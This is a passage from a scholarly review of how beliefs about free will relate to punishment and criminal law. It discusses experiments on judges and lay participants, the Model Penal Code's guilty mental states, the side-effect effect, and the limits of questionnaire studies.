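If about half of the judges read each kind of text, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations or more, but could easily have missed a smaller one. Judges also have training, precedents and legal limits, so their views about human nature have less influence on their decisions. The study therefore does not show that ordinary people would be equally unaffected, but it is evidence against the idea that popular articles about free will would soon lead to much shorter sentences in court.

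Judges respond to some scientific evidence. Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012) gave judges a case in which psychiatric evidence showed that the offender was a psychopath, and gave some of them additional evidence of a biological mechanism behind the disorder. According to Holtzman, in *Adjudicating Adjudication and the Problem of Epistemic Caution*, the judges who saw the biological evidence gave shorter sentences on average and were more likely to mention at least one mitigating factor in their written opinions. He adds that it is unclear whether other judges share the views of this sample.

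The two results are compatible, because a text about free will applies to everyone, while the biological evidence was about one offender. Persuading a judge that nobody is free gives her no particular reason to treat this defendant more leniently than the last one. But a judge who learns that this defendant's brain works differently may think he had less control than most people, even if she has no opinion about free will in general.

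The judges were also probably not excusing the offender just because his behaviour had causes. All of them knew he was a psychopath, and psychopathy must have some cause whether or not an expert describes it. Holtzman asks whether it is fair for an offender to serve longer because nobody presented the biological evidence. The judges may have taken the mechanism as proof that the disorder was real, or as evidence of how badly it impaired him. Or they may have reacted to the cause being physical, as people seem to have done when Nahmias described the inhabitants of Erta in terms of neurons.

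### What people express by "responsible"

Studies of belief and punishment assume that people who call a wrongdoer responsible, or say that he deserves punishment, mean something retributive. Shaw and Blakey tested this assumption in *Neuroscience, Free Will and Retribution*. Their participants read about a trial in 2080 of Mr Williams, who has burgled his neighbour's house. A neuroscientist testifies that his genes and environment made the burglary inevitable, but also that he made a conscious choice and understood why burglary is wrong. This second part of the testimony should have made participants less likely to infer bypassing.

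Participants then chose between saying that Mr Williams was morally responsible and saying that he was not. For three of the four groups, the "not responsible" option also included a condemnation of the burglary, a call for a sentence to protect society, or both.

| What the "not responsible" option added | Participants who chose "responsible" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.5% |
| That his actions were morally wrong | 31.3% |
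| That his sentence should aim to protect society | 26.8% |
| Both | 23.7% |

So "responsible" answers fell by more than 40% when people could condemn the crime and protect the public without calling Mr Williams responsible. Some participants in the first group had probably called him responsible because they did not want to seem to approve of burglary or to let a burglar go free. If the same is true of earlier studies, some people who held Bill or Jeremy Hall responsible in a deterministic world may not have thought he deserved to suffer.

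The longer options may also have attracted people for other reasons. A participant who thought that Mr Williams was responsible, but cared more about protecting society, could express the second opinion only by denying the first. Asking about each opinion separately would avoid this. Shaw and Blakey excluded everyone who failed a comprehension check, which left 602 people, but the sample sizes reported for their statistical tests of the percentages match the original 929. The drop from 41.5% to 23.7% is unlikely to be due to chance in either sample, but the drop to 31.3% could be if only the 602 were included.

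Later answers make it doubtful that participants who said "not responsible" had given up retribution. Of these participants, 43.7% agreed, at least slightly, that Mr Williams "deserves to be punished because he made a free choice and is blameworthy". Participants who called him responsible and agreed that he deserved punishment recommended an average of 12.4 months in prison, compared with 10.2 months among those who rejected both claims. The difference was only about two months, presumably because people who rejected retribution had other reasons to imprison a burglar.

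The 44-country survey has the same ambiguity. Someone who says that a driver deserves punishment for leaving the scene may want him to suffer, or may want drivers to leave a note next time. Walton and colleagues acknowledge that their question doesn't separate these motives. The first study by Shariff and colleagues did separate them, and Solum and colleagues' question about the rehabilitated murderer mostly did too. In both studies, stronger belief in free will was correlated with support for retribution in particular. This is the best correlational evidence for step (1), although the wish for retribution could still be strengthening the belief.

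### How large the effect could be

Suppose that the whole connection in the 44-country survey is causal, so that each standard deviation of belief in free will adds 0.11 points to a person's ratings of deserved punishment. A typical text lowers belief by 0.29 standard deviations, so it should lower those ratings by

$$0.29 \times 0.11 \approx 0.03 \text{ points}$$

on a scale from 1 to 7. That is less than 0.03 standard deviations of punitiveness. To have an 80% chance of detecting so small an effect, researchers would need roughly 20,000 people in each group. The experiments therefore can't show that belief has no effect on punishment. But Shariff and colleagues' halved sentences are far larger than anything the survey would lead us to expect. So either chance and selective publication exaggerated that result, or the texts reduced punishment by a route other than belief in free will.

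The same assumption gives a rough estimate of what would happen if people stopped believing in free will completely. Scores on the free will scale, which runs from 1 to 5, averaged 3.72 with a standard deviation of 0.75. A drop to 1 would be about 3.6 standard deviations, and would lower the average punishment rating from about 4.3 to 3.9. This estimate could be too low, because questionnaires measure belief imperfectly and a total loss of belief might have effects that small differences don't. It could also be too high, because it treats the whole correlation as an effect of belief.

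On this evidence, general belief in free will has at most a small effect on how much people punish, and possibly none. Any effect is probably on the wish to make wrongdoers suffer, and people who lost that wish would still have other reasons to support punishment. Greene and Cohen may therefore be right about which way doubts about free will would push public opinion, but the data give little reason to expect a large change. Whether people blame someone could still depend on whether they think that person has free will, whatever they believe about human beings in general.

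## What criminal law asks about a defendant, and how people judge a guilty mind

A jury decides whether one defendant is guilty, not whether people in general have free will, and the law tells jurors what to look for. If only free acts deserve punishment, we might expect the law to include free will among the conditions for guilt.

In American law, a prosecutor usually has to prove an act and a guilty mental state, or *mens rea*. An act is a bodily movement that the defendant makes intentionally while reasonably conscious. A sleepwalker who knocks someone down the stairs has not acted in this sense, so a court would acquit him. Even if the prosecutor proves an act and a guilty mental state, the defendant may have an excuse, such as insanity or duress.

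A body of lawyers, judges and academics published the Model Penal Code in 1962, and most American states have adopted it or borrowed from it. The code recognizes four guilty mental states. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) illustrates two of them with someone who shoots at a bird and kills a person. The table extends this example to the other two.

| Mental state | Definition | One killing, told four ways | Crime |
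|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | He wants to cause the result | A hunter wants a hiker dead and shoots him | Murder |
| Knowledge | He is aware that the result is practically certain | The hunter wants only a bird, but the hiker is standing in front of it, and he shoots through him | Murder |
| Recklessness | He consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | The hunter shoots at the bird just over the hiker's head, aware that he may hit him | Manslaughter |
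| Negligence | He should be aware of such a risk but is not | The hunter shoots into a bush without checking whether anyone is behind it | Negligent homicide |

Purpose depends on what the hunter wants, and the other three on how much risk he sees or should see. The differences can matter enormously to a defendant. In Colorado, a knowing killing carries a mandatory prison sentence of 16 to 48 years, while a reckless killer may get probation. (A jury can also convict a reckless killer of murder if he showed extreme indifference to human life.)

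### Morse's search for free will in the rules

In *The Non-Problem of Free Will in Forensic Psychiatry and Psychology*, Morse (2007) reviews these rules and finds that free will is not part of any of them. Neither the prosecutor nor the defendant has to prove whether the defendant had it. Under the code's test for insanity, jurors ask whether a mental disorder left him without substantial capacity to appreciate that his act was criminal or to obey the law. For duress, they ask whether someone threatened him with death or serious injury and whether a person of reasonable firmness would have given in.

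Lawyers and judges often say that an insane killer, or a man with a gun to his head, lacked free will. Morse thinks they are just restating the verdict in a confusing way. Once jurors have decided that a defendant faced a threat that a reasonably firm person would have yielded to, they learn nothing more by asking whether she had free will. He also cites *Clark v. Arizona* (2006), in which the US Supreme Court discussed both insanity and mens rea at length without mentioning free will.

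Morse's point that causes alone do not excuse also applies to abnormal causes. He imagines a burglar who would have stayed at home if mild mania had not given him energy and confidence. The mania helped cause the burglary, but the burglar understood what he was doing and why it was wrong, so he has no excuse.

Morse uses "free will" to mean libertarian free will. Many compatibilists would instead say that someone has free will if they can reason about what to do and nobody is coercing them. On that definition, insanity and duress *are* ways of lacking free will. So Morse has shown that jurors don't have to ask whether earlier causes determined what the defendant did, but not that the law ignores free will in every sense. This counts against step (2) of the four-step argument, at least if we treat legal rules as a record of what people require before they punish.

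An incompatibilist can accept all this and reply that the rules depend on free will, even though none of them mentions it. Morse answers by distinguishing internal from external critiques. An internal critic accepts that some people are responsible and argues about who they are, for example by proposing a broader insanity defence. An external critic argues that the whole practice of holding people responsible is incoherent or unjustified. Determinism can only support an external critique, because if it excuses the one defendant whose lawyer appeals to it, it excuses everyone. It can't explain why courts excuse a small child and convict an adult, since both would be equally determined.

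Morse rejects the external critique too. Even if determinism is true, some killers wanted their victims dead and others did not, some defendants can't tell right from wrong, and some face threats that most people never face. Courts could therefore go on drawing the same distinctions.

That is true, but it doesn't show that courts could fairly punish people based on those distinctions. A school could measure its pupils' heights in a deterministic world, and it would still be unfair to give prizes to the tall ones. Morse needs a further argument that purpose and rational capacity make punishment deserved, whatever caused them. He mentions two that compatibilists give. One is that people had good reasons to create the practice of holding one another responsible and don't need to base it on any ultimate metaphysical fact. The other is that the practice fits moral and political views we firmly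 hold.

The legal philosopher Michael Moore agrees with Morse that causes alone do not excuse, but finds Morse's internal defence incomplete. He thinks only a worked-out compatibilist moral philosophy can answer the external critic. Morse has moved some way towards this position. In *Responsibility and Mental Capacity*, Morse (2013) writes that if something like determinism is true, compatibilism is "the only secure basis for criminal responsibility". The law would then depend on a disputed philosophical claim, though not on the claim that human choices are uncaused.

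### What the Supreme Court has said

Some judges have described the law's foundations differently. Joseph Morissette collected spent bomb casings from a government bombing range and sold them as scrap. He said he thought the government had abandoned them, but the trial judge would not let the jury acquit him on that basis. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1952 because the government had not been required to prove a guilty mind. In its opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the Court wrote that the requirement of intention is as "universal and persistent" in mature legal systems as the belief in "freedom of the human will". It added that this belief implies that a normal person has the ability and the duty to choose between good and evil.

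The Court said that the two ideas are equally widespread, not that one depends on the other. But in *United States v. Grayson* (1978) it quoted the passage and called belief in freedom of the will a "foundation stone" of the legal system, particularly of punishment. Grayson had escaped from prison, and the judge who sentenced him took into account that he had, in the judge's opinion, lied in court about his reasons. In an earlier case, a lower court had reasoned that such lies reveal little about a defendant's character, because fear of prison puts anyone under pressure to deny the crime. The Supreme Court objected that this reasoning rested partly on a deterministic view of human conduct, which it considered inconsistent with the principles of criminal justice.

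A condition for guilt is a working criterion if a verdict can depend on it. Free will was not a working criterion in either case. Morissette's guilt depended on whether he knew that the casings still belonged to someone, and the Court would have reached the same result without its remark about the will. In *Grayson*, the remark helped answer an argument about what evidence a sentencing judge may consider, but nobody had to find out whether Grayson's own will was free when he escaped or testified.

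The remarks are better evidence of a background justification, a belief that judges fall back on when they explain why punishment is fair. But it is unclear whether that belief is libertarian. The "determinism" the Court rejected in *Grayson* was the idea that a frightened defendant can hardly be expected to tell the truth. A compatibilist can reject that too, since many frightened people do tell the truth. The ability the Court attributes to the "normal" individual also sounds like the general capacity Morse describes, which children and some mentally ill people lack. If the Court had meant exemption from determinism, it would have had no reason to single out normal people.

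A background belief can also have little influence on what people do. Genschow and his colleagues found that professional judges did not recommend shorter sentences after reading texts that weakened their belief in free will. This fits the idea that people mostly use the belief to explain punishment, though a judge who gave it up permanently might eventually want different laws.

### Whether being guided by reasons requires an open choice

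David Hodgson, who was an appeal judge in New South Wales, argues in *Responsibility and Good Reasons* that Morse's criterion already contains the libertarian idea. He accepts that a responsible person is one who can grasp good reasons and be guided by them, but thinks Morse has not looked closely enough at what this involves.

Suppose a hungry man must choose between eating and keeping a promise to meet a friend. According to Hodgson, hunger and obligation have no common unit, so the man can't choose by working out which is greater. His reasons alone don't settle the choice, and he settles it by consciously deciding. Hodgson thinks we hold people responsible because they settle such choices themselves. If unconscious physical processes settled everything in advance, the man's sense of deciding would be an illusion, and it would be wrong to say that reasons had guided him. Hodgson doesn't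 claim to have refuted determinism, but he concludes that the law should at least leave the question open.

The weak point is the step from "his reasons did not settle it" to "nothing settled it beforehand". The man's character, his habits and how vividly he imagines his friend waiting are not on the list of reasons, but they could settle what he does even if hunger and obligation can't be measured on a common scale. Hodgson would say that the man's conscious decision then contributes nothing of its own. But that seems to assume that a fully caused decision has no effect, which is close to the bypassing that Murray and Nahmias found among survey participants. Hodgson was an experienced judge who had written about the subject for years, which suggests that inattention isn't the only reason people make this assumption.

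Hodgson's objection is stronger when applied to capacity. Morse compares the capacity for rational conduct to the ability to speak English, which English speakers keep while they are silent. In that sense, a thief could have obeyed the law, because she has the general ability to follow rules. But an incompatibilist wants to know whether she could have obeyed it with exactly the same past, which determinism rules out. The same difficulty arises in the code's insanity test, which refers to a person's capacity to conform to the law. Jurors who find a defendant sane have in effect found that he could have obeyed, but the code does not define which sense of "could" they should use.

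This is where free will comes closest to being a working criterion. Simmons, in *Free Will and Law*, thinks the issue is present throughout legal discourse, though mostly unstated. He also reports Moore's objection that an account of excuses based on capacity can't set determinism aside, because it still depends on whether the defendant could have acted otherwise. In practice, though, jurors judge a defendant's capacity from evidence about how his disorder affected him, not about whether the laws of nature left him an alternative. A juror with a libertarian idea of "could" and one with a compatibilist idea would hear the same psychiatrist and could easily reach the same verdict.

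*Freedom and Function* (2008), a commentary written for forensic psychiatrists, borrows a more practical argument from the legal philosopher Herbert Hart. As long as we don't know whether determinism is true, we can ask what kind of legal system we would prefer. Hart thought we would prefer a system that holds people liable only for what they properly chose to do, just as we want wills and contracts to be valid only if people properly chose to make them. This gives us a reason to care about choice whether or not our choices are determined. It explains why we would want to limit punishment to people who chose their crimes, but it doesn't show that those people deserve to suffer.

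### Sorting guilty minds

Jurors have to work out what was in a defendant's mind. Shen and colleagues tested whether ordinary people can use the code's categories of guilty mental state. They invented 30 situations in which a man called John causes harm, from spilling coffee on junk mail to killing someone. Each situation had five versions, one for each guilty mental state and one in which John was blameless. Each version had three sentences, and only the second differed. In one situation, John drops planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. In the reckless version, he leaves the planks there, aware of a substantial risk that someone will hit them.

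Each participant read only one version of each situation. Without seeing any legal definitions, 196 people rated how much John should be punished, from 0 to 9. They punished him most when he acted purposely and least when he was blameless, with negligence second from the bottom, as the code's drafters would have expected. But they treated knowledge and recklessness almost alike. The two ratings differed significantly in only six of the 30 situations, and in one of those the reckless John got the harsher punishment. Other participants, who read the definitions first or had them on the screen throughout, gave much the same answers.

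People either could not tell knowledge from recklessness or didn't think the difference mattered. To find out which, Shen and colleagues gave 201 people the definitions and asked which one best matched John's state of mind. Guessing would have produced 20% correct answers. Participants recognized purpose and blamelessness easily, but when John was reckless they were slightly more likely to call him knowing (42%) than reckless (40%). The stories were clear enough that nine professors of criminal law got 84% right.

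Poor wording may have caused some of the trouble. The definition of recklessness said that the person "consciously disregards" a risk, but someone who knows that harm is practically certain also disregards a risk, and a bigger one. *The Language of Mens Rea* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2014) therefore simplified the definitions and repeated both tasks with new participants.

| John's state of mind | Sorted correctly, original definitions | Sorted correctly, simpler definitions | Average punishment, simpler definitions |
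|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 78% | 81% | 5.7 |
| Knowledge | 50% | 53% | 4.9 |
| Recklessness | 40% | 47% | 4.8 |
| Negligence | 48% | 63% | 3.4 |
| Blameless | 88% | 78% | 1.4 |

They then also rewrote the reckless stories for nine of the situations, removing phrases such as "but simply doesn't care" and making some of the risks sound smaller. When John "realizes it is very likely" that he will cause harm but goes ahead, 42% of people recognized recklessness, compared with 70% when he only "realizes there is some risk". Across all the reworded stories, accuracy rose to 59%, and in most of the remaining mistakes people classified John as knowing when he was reckless.

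Although people could now more easily tell the knowing John from the reckless John, the difference between the punishments they gave the two stayed as small as before. Ginther and colleagues conclude that people see no clear moral difference between knowing that you will hurt someone and knowingly risking it.

They may be right, but different people did the sorting and the punishing, so we can't be sure that those who punished had noticed the difference. An earlier experiment by Shen and colleagues had the same people do both tasks. Even those who sorted at least 75% of the stories correctly did not punish knowledge significantly more than recklessness. But when people in a study by Paul Robinson and John Darley in the early 1990s saw all the versions of a story one after another, they assigned more liability to knowledge than to recklessness. People may therefore accept the distinction when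 a comparison makes it obvious but not think of it when they judge a single case, as jurors do.

These results bear on the view that people blame on the basis of choice and intention. In all four guilty versions, nobody forces John to act and the harm is the same, but the average punishment falls from 5.7 for purpose to 3.4 for negligence. John's state of mind can explain that difference, but his freedom can't if it is the same throughout. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked about blame. Free will could still be a condition John has to meet before anyone blames him at all, because a factor can be necessary for blame without explaining differences in an experiment where it never varies.

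### Whether a bad outcome makes an act look intentional

An experiment that Joshua Knobe published in 2003 suggests that people sometimes blame someone before judging whether he acted intentionally, which would mean that their blame isn't always based on that judgment. Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories about a company chairman. In the first, the chairman learns that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment, says that he doesn't care about the environment and just wants the profits, and starts the programme. Of the people who read this story, 82% said that he harmed the environment intentionally. In the second, the programme will help the environment, and the chairman cares just as little about that. Only 23% of the people who read this version said that he helped the environment intentionally.

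In the code's terms, the chairman's mental state is the same in both stories. He knows what will happen to the environment, but it isn't his purpose. The obvious difference is that one side effect is bad and the other good, so people's moral views seem to affect whether they call an outcome intentional.

Small risks can produce similar judgments. Ginther and colleagues describe a study by Pam Mueller, Lawrence Solan and John Darley about a worker who is electrocuted during an emergency repair. Even when his employer had thought there was only a 3% chance of this, 35% of participants said the employer had acted intentionally.

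Legal training does not seem to prevent the effect. In a 2017 study, Markus Kneer and Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde presented professional French judges with cases of harmful side effects. The judges were also more willing to call a side effect intentional when it was bad, and increasingly so the worse it was. This is awkward for criminal law, which is supposed to treat how much damage someone does and whether he meant to do it as separate questions.

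But calling an act "intentional" is different from finding that the person acted with purpose. In the sorting experiment by Shen and colleagues, every story in which John knew that he would cause harm was about a harmful side effect, like the chairman's. With the definitions in front of them, participants chose purpose for only 9% of these stories. So people can apparently distinguish foreseen harm from intended harm when the difference is explained to them, and the ordinary word "intentionally" may cover both.

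The trouble may be worse at a trial, where jurors have to infer what the defendant was thinking from the evidence. Participants in the sorting experiments read that John was "practically certain" or "wasn't paying attention". Beattey and Fondacaro (2018), in *The misjudgment of criminal responsibility*, tested mock jurors under conditions closer to a trial. Surprisingly often, the jurors decided that the defendant had acted with purpose when legal experts thought the facts showed only negligence or recklessness. Beattey and Fondacaro had predicted this, reasoning that people tend to assume that others are in control of what they do.

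Philosophers disagree about whether the side-effect finding reveals a mistake. Knobe has argued that people consider an act's moral status, among other things, when they apply the concept of intentional action. Edouard Machery replied that Knobe had no principled way to separate what the concept requires from what merely influences people when they use it. Nichols and Knobe faced the same problem when they tried to decide whether emotion distorts judgments of responsibility or is a proper part of making them.

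People may instead be responding to the chairman's reasons. Learning about the harm gives him a reason to stop, which he overrides, while learning about the benefit gives him no such reason. If people call an effect intentional when someone goes ahead *in spite of* it, they could give both answers without wanting to punish anybody. This explains less easily why the French judges found more intention when the damage was worse, unless they thought that ignoring a stronger reason shows a more deliberate choice.

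People attribute more intention to an act when its outcome is worse, so their judgments of intention may depend partly on blame. This weakens the case for treating intention as a firmer basis for blame than free will. Critics might make that case in response to Clark and her colleagues, who argue that people attribute free will to wrongdoers because they want to punish them. In studies like Shepherd's, where ratings of free will, intention and responsibility all moved together, the judgments could have influenced one another.

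### What a finding of purpose can show

If a jury decides that the hunter wanted the hiker dead, we still can't tell whether the jurors have a compatibilist or a libertarian concept of free will. A man can want someone dead, and shoot him for that reason, whether or not the past and the laws of nature made the shooting inevitable, so jurors with either concept would find purpose in an ordinary murder.

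The point can be put in terms of probability. Let $E$ be the fact that people find purpose in cases like the hunter's, let $C$ be the hypothesis that their concept of free will is compatibilist, and let $L$ be the hypothesis that it is libertarian. Then

$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(L \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid L)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(L)}.$$

The fraction on the left is the odds of $C$ against $L$ once we know $E$. If $E$ is equally probable under both hypotheses, the middle fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The evidence from the code also leaves the odds unchanged. Legislators with either concept could have written its four definitions, because none of them mentions what causes a person's purposes.

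A compatibilist therefore can't use the fact that people blame according to mens rea to show that their concept of free will is compatible with determinism. People may assume, as nearly all of Nichols and Knobe's participants did, that human choices are undetermined, and see no need to mention it. Someone with that belief could apply the code all her life without finding out whether she would blame a killer whose choice was determined.

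Judgments of mens rea would be more informative if people made them about a deterministic world. Morse accepts that nobody could be responsible if we were all automata, because then nobody would act for reasons. He sees this as a separate threat from determinism, and logically it is. But some of Rose and Nichols's participants denied that anyone in a deterministic universe makes decisions, and they may also think that nobody there has a purpose. If so, in their view determinism would rule out mens rea, and it would threaten a law that relied only on mens rea as much as one that required free will.

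To test this, researchers could set the story of the hunter and the hiker in a deterministic universe and in one where decisions are undetermined, with a version for each of the four mental states. Each participant would read one of the eight versions and rate whether the hunter wanted the hiker to die, whether he knew that the hiker would die, whether he decided to shoot, and whether the hiker would have lived if the hunter had decided not to shoot. They would also rate whether the hunter acted freely and how much he was to blame. The table gives the expected answers about the hunter who kills on purpose in the deterministic universe.

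| What people think about determinism | Had a purpose | His decision made a difference | Acted freely | Blame, compared with the undetermined universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It leaves free will intact | Yes | Yes | Yes | The same |
| It removes free will, but blame doesn't require free will | Yes | Yes | No | The same |
| It removes free will, and blame requires free will | Yes | Yes | No | Lower |
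| It stops decisions from having effects | Yes | No | No | Lower |
| It removes purposes and decisions altogether | No | No | No | Lower |

Most studies of determinism have compared only the last two columns, where three of the five positions look alike. Answers about purpose and the effects of decisions would distinguish these three. Only people in the third row would be incompatibilists in the usual philosophical sense, who think that a man can kill on purpose and still not deserve blame because his purpose was determined.

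Questions about knowledge would serve as a check. A hunter whose actions are determined can still see the hiker in front of the bird as well as anyone else can, and seeing him doesn't involve a decision. If people said that the hunter knew the hiker would die but denied that he had decided to shoot, their difficulty would be specifically with the will. If they denied that he knew anything, they would probably be imagining him as a robot.

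The researchers would need to account for the side-effect finding, since the hiker's death could itself raise ratings of purpose. They could add versions in which the bullet misses, or have separate groups rate mens rea and blame. They would also need to check for intrusion, because a participant who makes that mistake would be judging an ordinary murderer.

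## Whether answers to questionnaires show how people use the concept

Many English speakers, if asked when to use "an" instead of "a", will answer that "an" goes before a vowel, meaning a vowel letter. But they say "a university" and "an hour", because in speech they choose the article by the sound that follows it, so a linguist who relied on their answer would describe English incorrectly.

People's views about free will may be just as poor a guide to how they use the concept. A woman who tells a researcher that nobody in Universe A can be responsible is stating a view, but she applies the concept when she excuses the clerk held at gunpoint and blames the one who stole, perhaps without thinking about her view. Step (2) of the four-step argument is about the concept people apply, so her view supports that step only if the view guides her blame or at least describes it correctly. Stated rules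 do sometimes guide people. Someone taught at school never to end a sentence with a preposition may rewrite a letter to avoid doing so.

In *Free Will and Experimental Philosophy*, Sommers criticizes the research through a dialogue, an "intervention" for an experimental philosopher who works on free will. He thinks researchers have focused too much on whether people find free will compatible with determinism. Outside philosophy, hardly anyone has to settle that before blaming someone. Incompatibilists often argue from simpler principles. One is that if nobody is responsible for $p$, and nobody is responsible for the fact that $p$ leads to $q$, then nobody is responsible for $q$. People could rely on this principle when they excuse a driver whose brakes failed without warning, even if they had never thought about determinism. Researchers could test whether people follow it in such cases without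 describing a deterministic universe to them.

### What a "yes" can mean

In *One more time*, Giraud, Neves Leal and Cova (2023) told participants about a world that keeps repeating the same thirty years. The same causes there always have the same consequences, so Albert shoots his neighbour for money every time. The researchers kept only participants who answered that he would do so in 100 repetitions out of 100. Yet 94% of them said yes when asked whether he could have chosen not to.

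The researchers then asked what people meant by this apparently contradictory "yes". Of those who gave it, 55% meant only that Albert might have chosen differently if his desires, beliefs or character had been different. Determinism allows this conditional ability to do otherwise. Another 41% meant that he might have chosen differently even with the same desires, beliefs and character.

The second answer is still ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether the rest of the past stayed the same. Albert could have kept his character but changed his mind because a child walked in. In a later study, about a man who steals a slice of cheesecake, the corresponding option also held everything else in the past fixed. Of those who had said yes, 20% chose this option, while 72% chose one of two conditional options. So a plain yes-or-no question doesn't distinguish people who accept the determinism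 in the story from people who reject it.

People may also use the word "free" in different senses. *Freedom From What?* (2022) reports that participants who thought determinism excludes freedom generally still accepted that desires and decisions cause actions. The paper suggests that this is because they were not thinking about freedom from constraint. If so, they could deny that anyone in a deterministic world is free in one sense, and still excuse only people who act at gunpoint, because those people lack freedom in another sense. Their answers about determinism would then be weak evidence about the sense of "free" that matters to blame.

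### Questions that influence the answers

Asking people to blame someone can also change what they say about determinism. In *Questioning the Free Will Comprehension Question*, Cokely and Feltz described psychologists who think that events before our birth completely cause our thoughts, desires and plans. Some participants also read that, if the psychologists are right and the world were exactly re-created, people would make all the same decisions. Cokely and Feltz then asked whether this was true according to the psychologists, which the text had already answered.

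Of 49 people who answered this question first, 67% got it right. In a second experiment, 98 people first judged whether John, who kills his wife to marry his lover, acted of his own free will and was responsible. Only 43% of them then got the question right. Cokely and Feltz suggest that a shocking crime makes it harder for people to give an answer that seems to conflict with a judgment they have just made. But the two groups came from separate experiments, so they may have differed in other ways. And order made no difference for people who had not read the extra sentence, about 40% of whom were right either way.

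Participants may also infer what the researcher wants to hear. In ordinary conversation, we ask whether someone acted of her own free will when there is reason to doubt it, for example when she signed a confession after a night in a police cell. Someone who has just read that everything in Universe A is completely caused may suppose that the researcher considers this a reason for doubt, and answer no to cooperate. Assigning people at random to Universe A or Universe B doesn't solve the problem, because only those who read about Universe A receive the hint. Researchers could weaken the hint by mentioning the causes among many other facts about the agent, but participants might then overlook them.

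### Why scales and judgments of cases disagree

People's answers to general questionnaires about free will poorly predict how they judge particular people. For example, Monroe and colleagues made participants less inclined to agree that they had free will, but this did not reliably change how much the participants blamed a thief.

Part of the poor agreement between scales and judgments may come from imprecise measurement. If $\rho$ is the true correlation between two opinions, and $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the measures, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect precision, researchers can expect to observe a correlation of

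$$r = \rho\sqrt{R_x R_y}.$$

*Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries* gives a reliability of 0.78 for its five-item scale. If a single judgment about a thief had a reliability of 0.5, measurement error would make a true correlation of 0.5 between the scale and the judgment appear as about 0.31. A weak correlation therefore doesn't prove that people use one concept when they answer the scale and another when they judge the case.

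But scales probably also measure something different. One item in the 44-country survey is "People have complete free will". Someone who thinks that habit and advertising influence everyone's choices could disagree with it and still have no doubt that the clerk took the money freely. Lam and Yeung, in *Folk Conceptions of Free Will*, reviewed 36 studies with 10,176 participants and concluded that researchers need to distinguish having free will from being able to exercise it. If free will is a capacity that people keep in every situation, the clerk at gunpoint still has it but can't exercise it. Scales mostly measure belief in the capacity, while blame seems to depend more on whether a person could use it.

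Questionnaires may also measure theories that people don't use when they blame someone. *Free will beliefs are better predicted by dualism than determinism beliefs* reports a large survey in the United States and Singapore, in which belief in free will was related to libertarian and compatibilist ideas, but most strongly to dualism, the idea that the mind is separate from the body. Perhaps people think that someone needs a non-physical mind to be free. But they don't check whether a person has one before blaming her, and the survey can't show whether they would stop blaming her if they became convinced that she had none.

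### Living the same day again

A universe in which everything is "completely caused" is far from ordinary life. So are time loops, but many people know them from films such as *Groundhog Day*. William James used a similar device to explain determinism. He asked his audience to imagine that he walks home along one street, that some power then wipes out the ten minutes this took and puts him back where he started, and that he takes a different street the second time. A determinist has to say that one of the two walks was impossible from the start.

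Giraud and colleagues used this idea in five studies, hoping people would understand determinism without being taught it. The first included the stories of Bob and Charlie that Cova discusses in his defence of natural compatibilism. Each of the other four kept only the roughly 180 to 220 people who had said that the act would recur every time. The table shows the percentages of people who answered above the midpoint of the scale.

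| Story | Acted of his own free will | Deserved blame |
|---|---|---|
| Al kills a neighbour in a one-day loop | 95% | 94% |
| Al does so in a loop that begins before his birth | 98% | 94% |
| The same, with an explanation of why everything recurs | 90% | 89% |
| Fred steals cheesecake on a day that keeps rewinding | 93% | 96% |

The second version answers a possible objection to the first. Some libertarians, including Kane, think that a man whose character determines what he does today may still be free if earlier, undetermined choices formed that character. A loop that begins before Al's birth rules out such choices.

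These percentages are higher than those for Jeremy Hall. In the two studies that measured the bypassing mistake, the third and last in the table, few participants made it (8% and 25%). Most agreed with statements meant to detect intrusion, but Giraud and colleagues argue that words such as "could" make those statements ambiguous. Even among the few dozen people in each study who did not agree with them overall, 95% and 89% attributed free will. These results are some of the best evidence for natural compatibilism.

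In the first study, participants judged Harry, who has a 50% chance of agreeing to a murder each time, to be no freer than Bob and Charlie, who always agree. Giraud and colleagues infer that determinism doesn't matter to people. This result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because libertarians think freedom requires control over which way a decision goes, and the story gives Harry only a chance of going either way.

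Questions about time loops probably get closer than questions about Universe A to the concept people use when they blame someone, because the reader judges a man who behaves like any other murderer. This resemblance is also their main limit, because a reader can predict that Al will shoot every time but forget the loop when she judges him. Her answer would then show what she thinks of an ordinary murder. Participants in the last two studies read the explanation of determinism shortly before they judged the man, which makes forgetting the loop less likely but doesn't rule it out.

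### A marble that seems free

In *Beyond the Courtroom*, Machery, Kneer and colleagues object to the approach that nearly all of this research takes. They call it the "courtroom approach" because participants consider a description and reach a verdict, as a judge does. They argue that in everyday life we often just see that someone is acting freely. Cues such as changing direction without being pushed, stopping and starting, and responding to other things make us see an object as an agent, and Machery and colleagues think the same cues make us see it as free.

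To test this, they showed each of 782 people one of four twelve-second cartoons. In each, a mouse tries to open a door to a room with cheese in it, and a marble rolls in and either opens the door or blocks it. The marble rolls as a real one would in two cartoons, while in the other two it moves by itself, stops and starts, and responds to the mouse. Participants rated whether the marble seemed to act "of its own free will" and to control its movements. They also rated whether it seemed to have beliefs and wants, and whether its path seemed to follow from the laws of motion and the shape of the room.

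The way the marble moved accounted for about 41% of the variation in the ratings of free will, a very large effect. In a mediation analysis, the beliefs, knowledge, wants and intentions that people attributed to the marble explained most of this effect. Whether people thought the marble's path was determined explained a small part of it when Machery and colleagues considered that factor alone, but made no significant difference once the analysis included these mental states.

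They conclude that perceptual judgments about free will "have nothing to do with determinism". The experiment doesn't support such a broad claim, because the questions were about *mechanical* causes. Participants who denied that the walls and the laws of motion determined the marble's path could still have thought that the marble's wants determined it. The result fits the view that people call an agent free when its own beliefs and desires guide it, but nobody asked the participants whether anything caused those beliefs and desires.

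It is also unclear how much of this was perception. Participants watched the cartoon, read all the questions, and watched it again before answering, so during the second viewing they knew that the researchers were interested in free will. They also rated only how the marble *seemed*. A person can say that a marble seems to want something without believing that it does, just as she can say that a stick in water looks bent without believing that it is.

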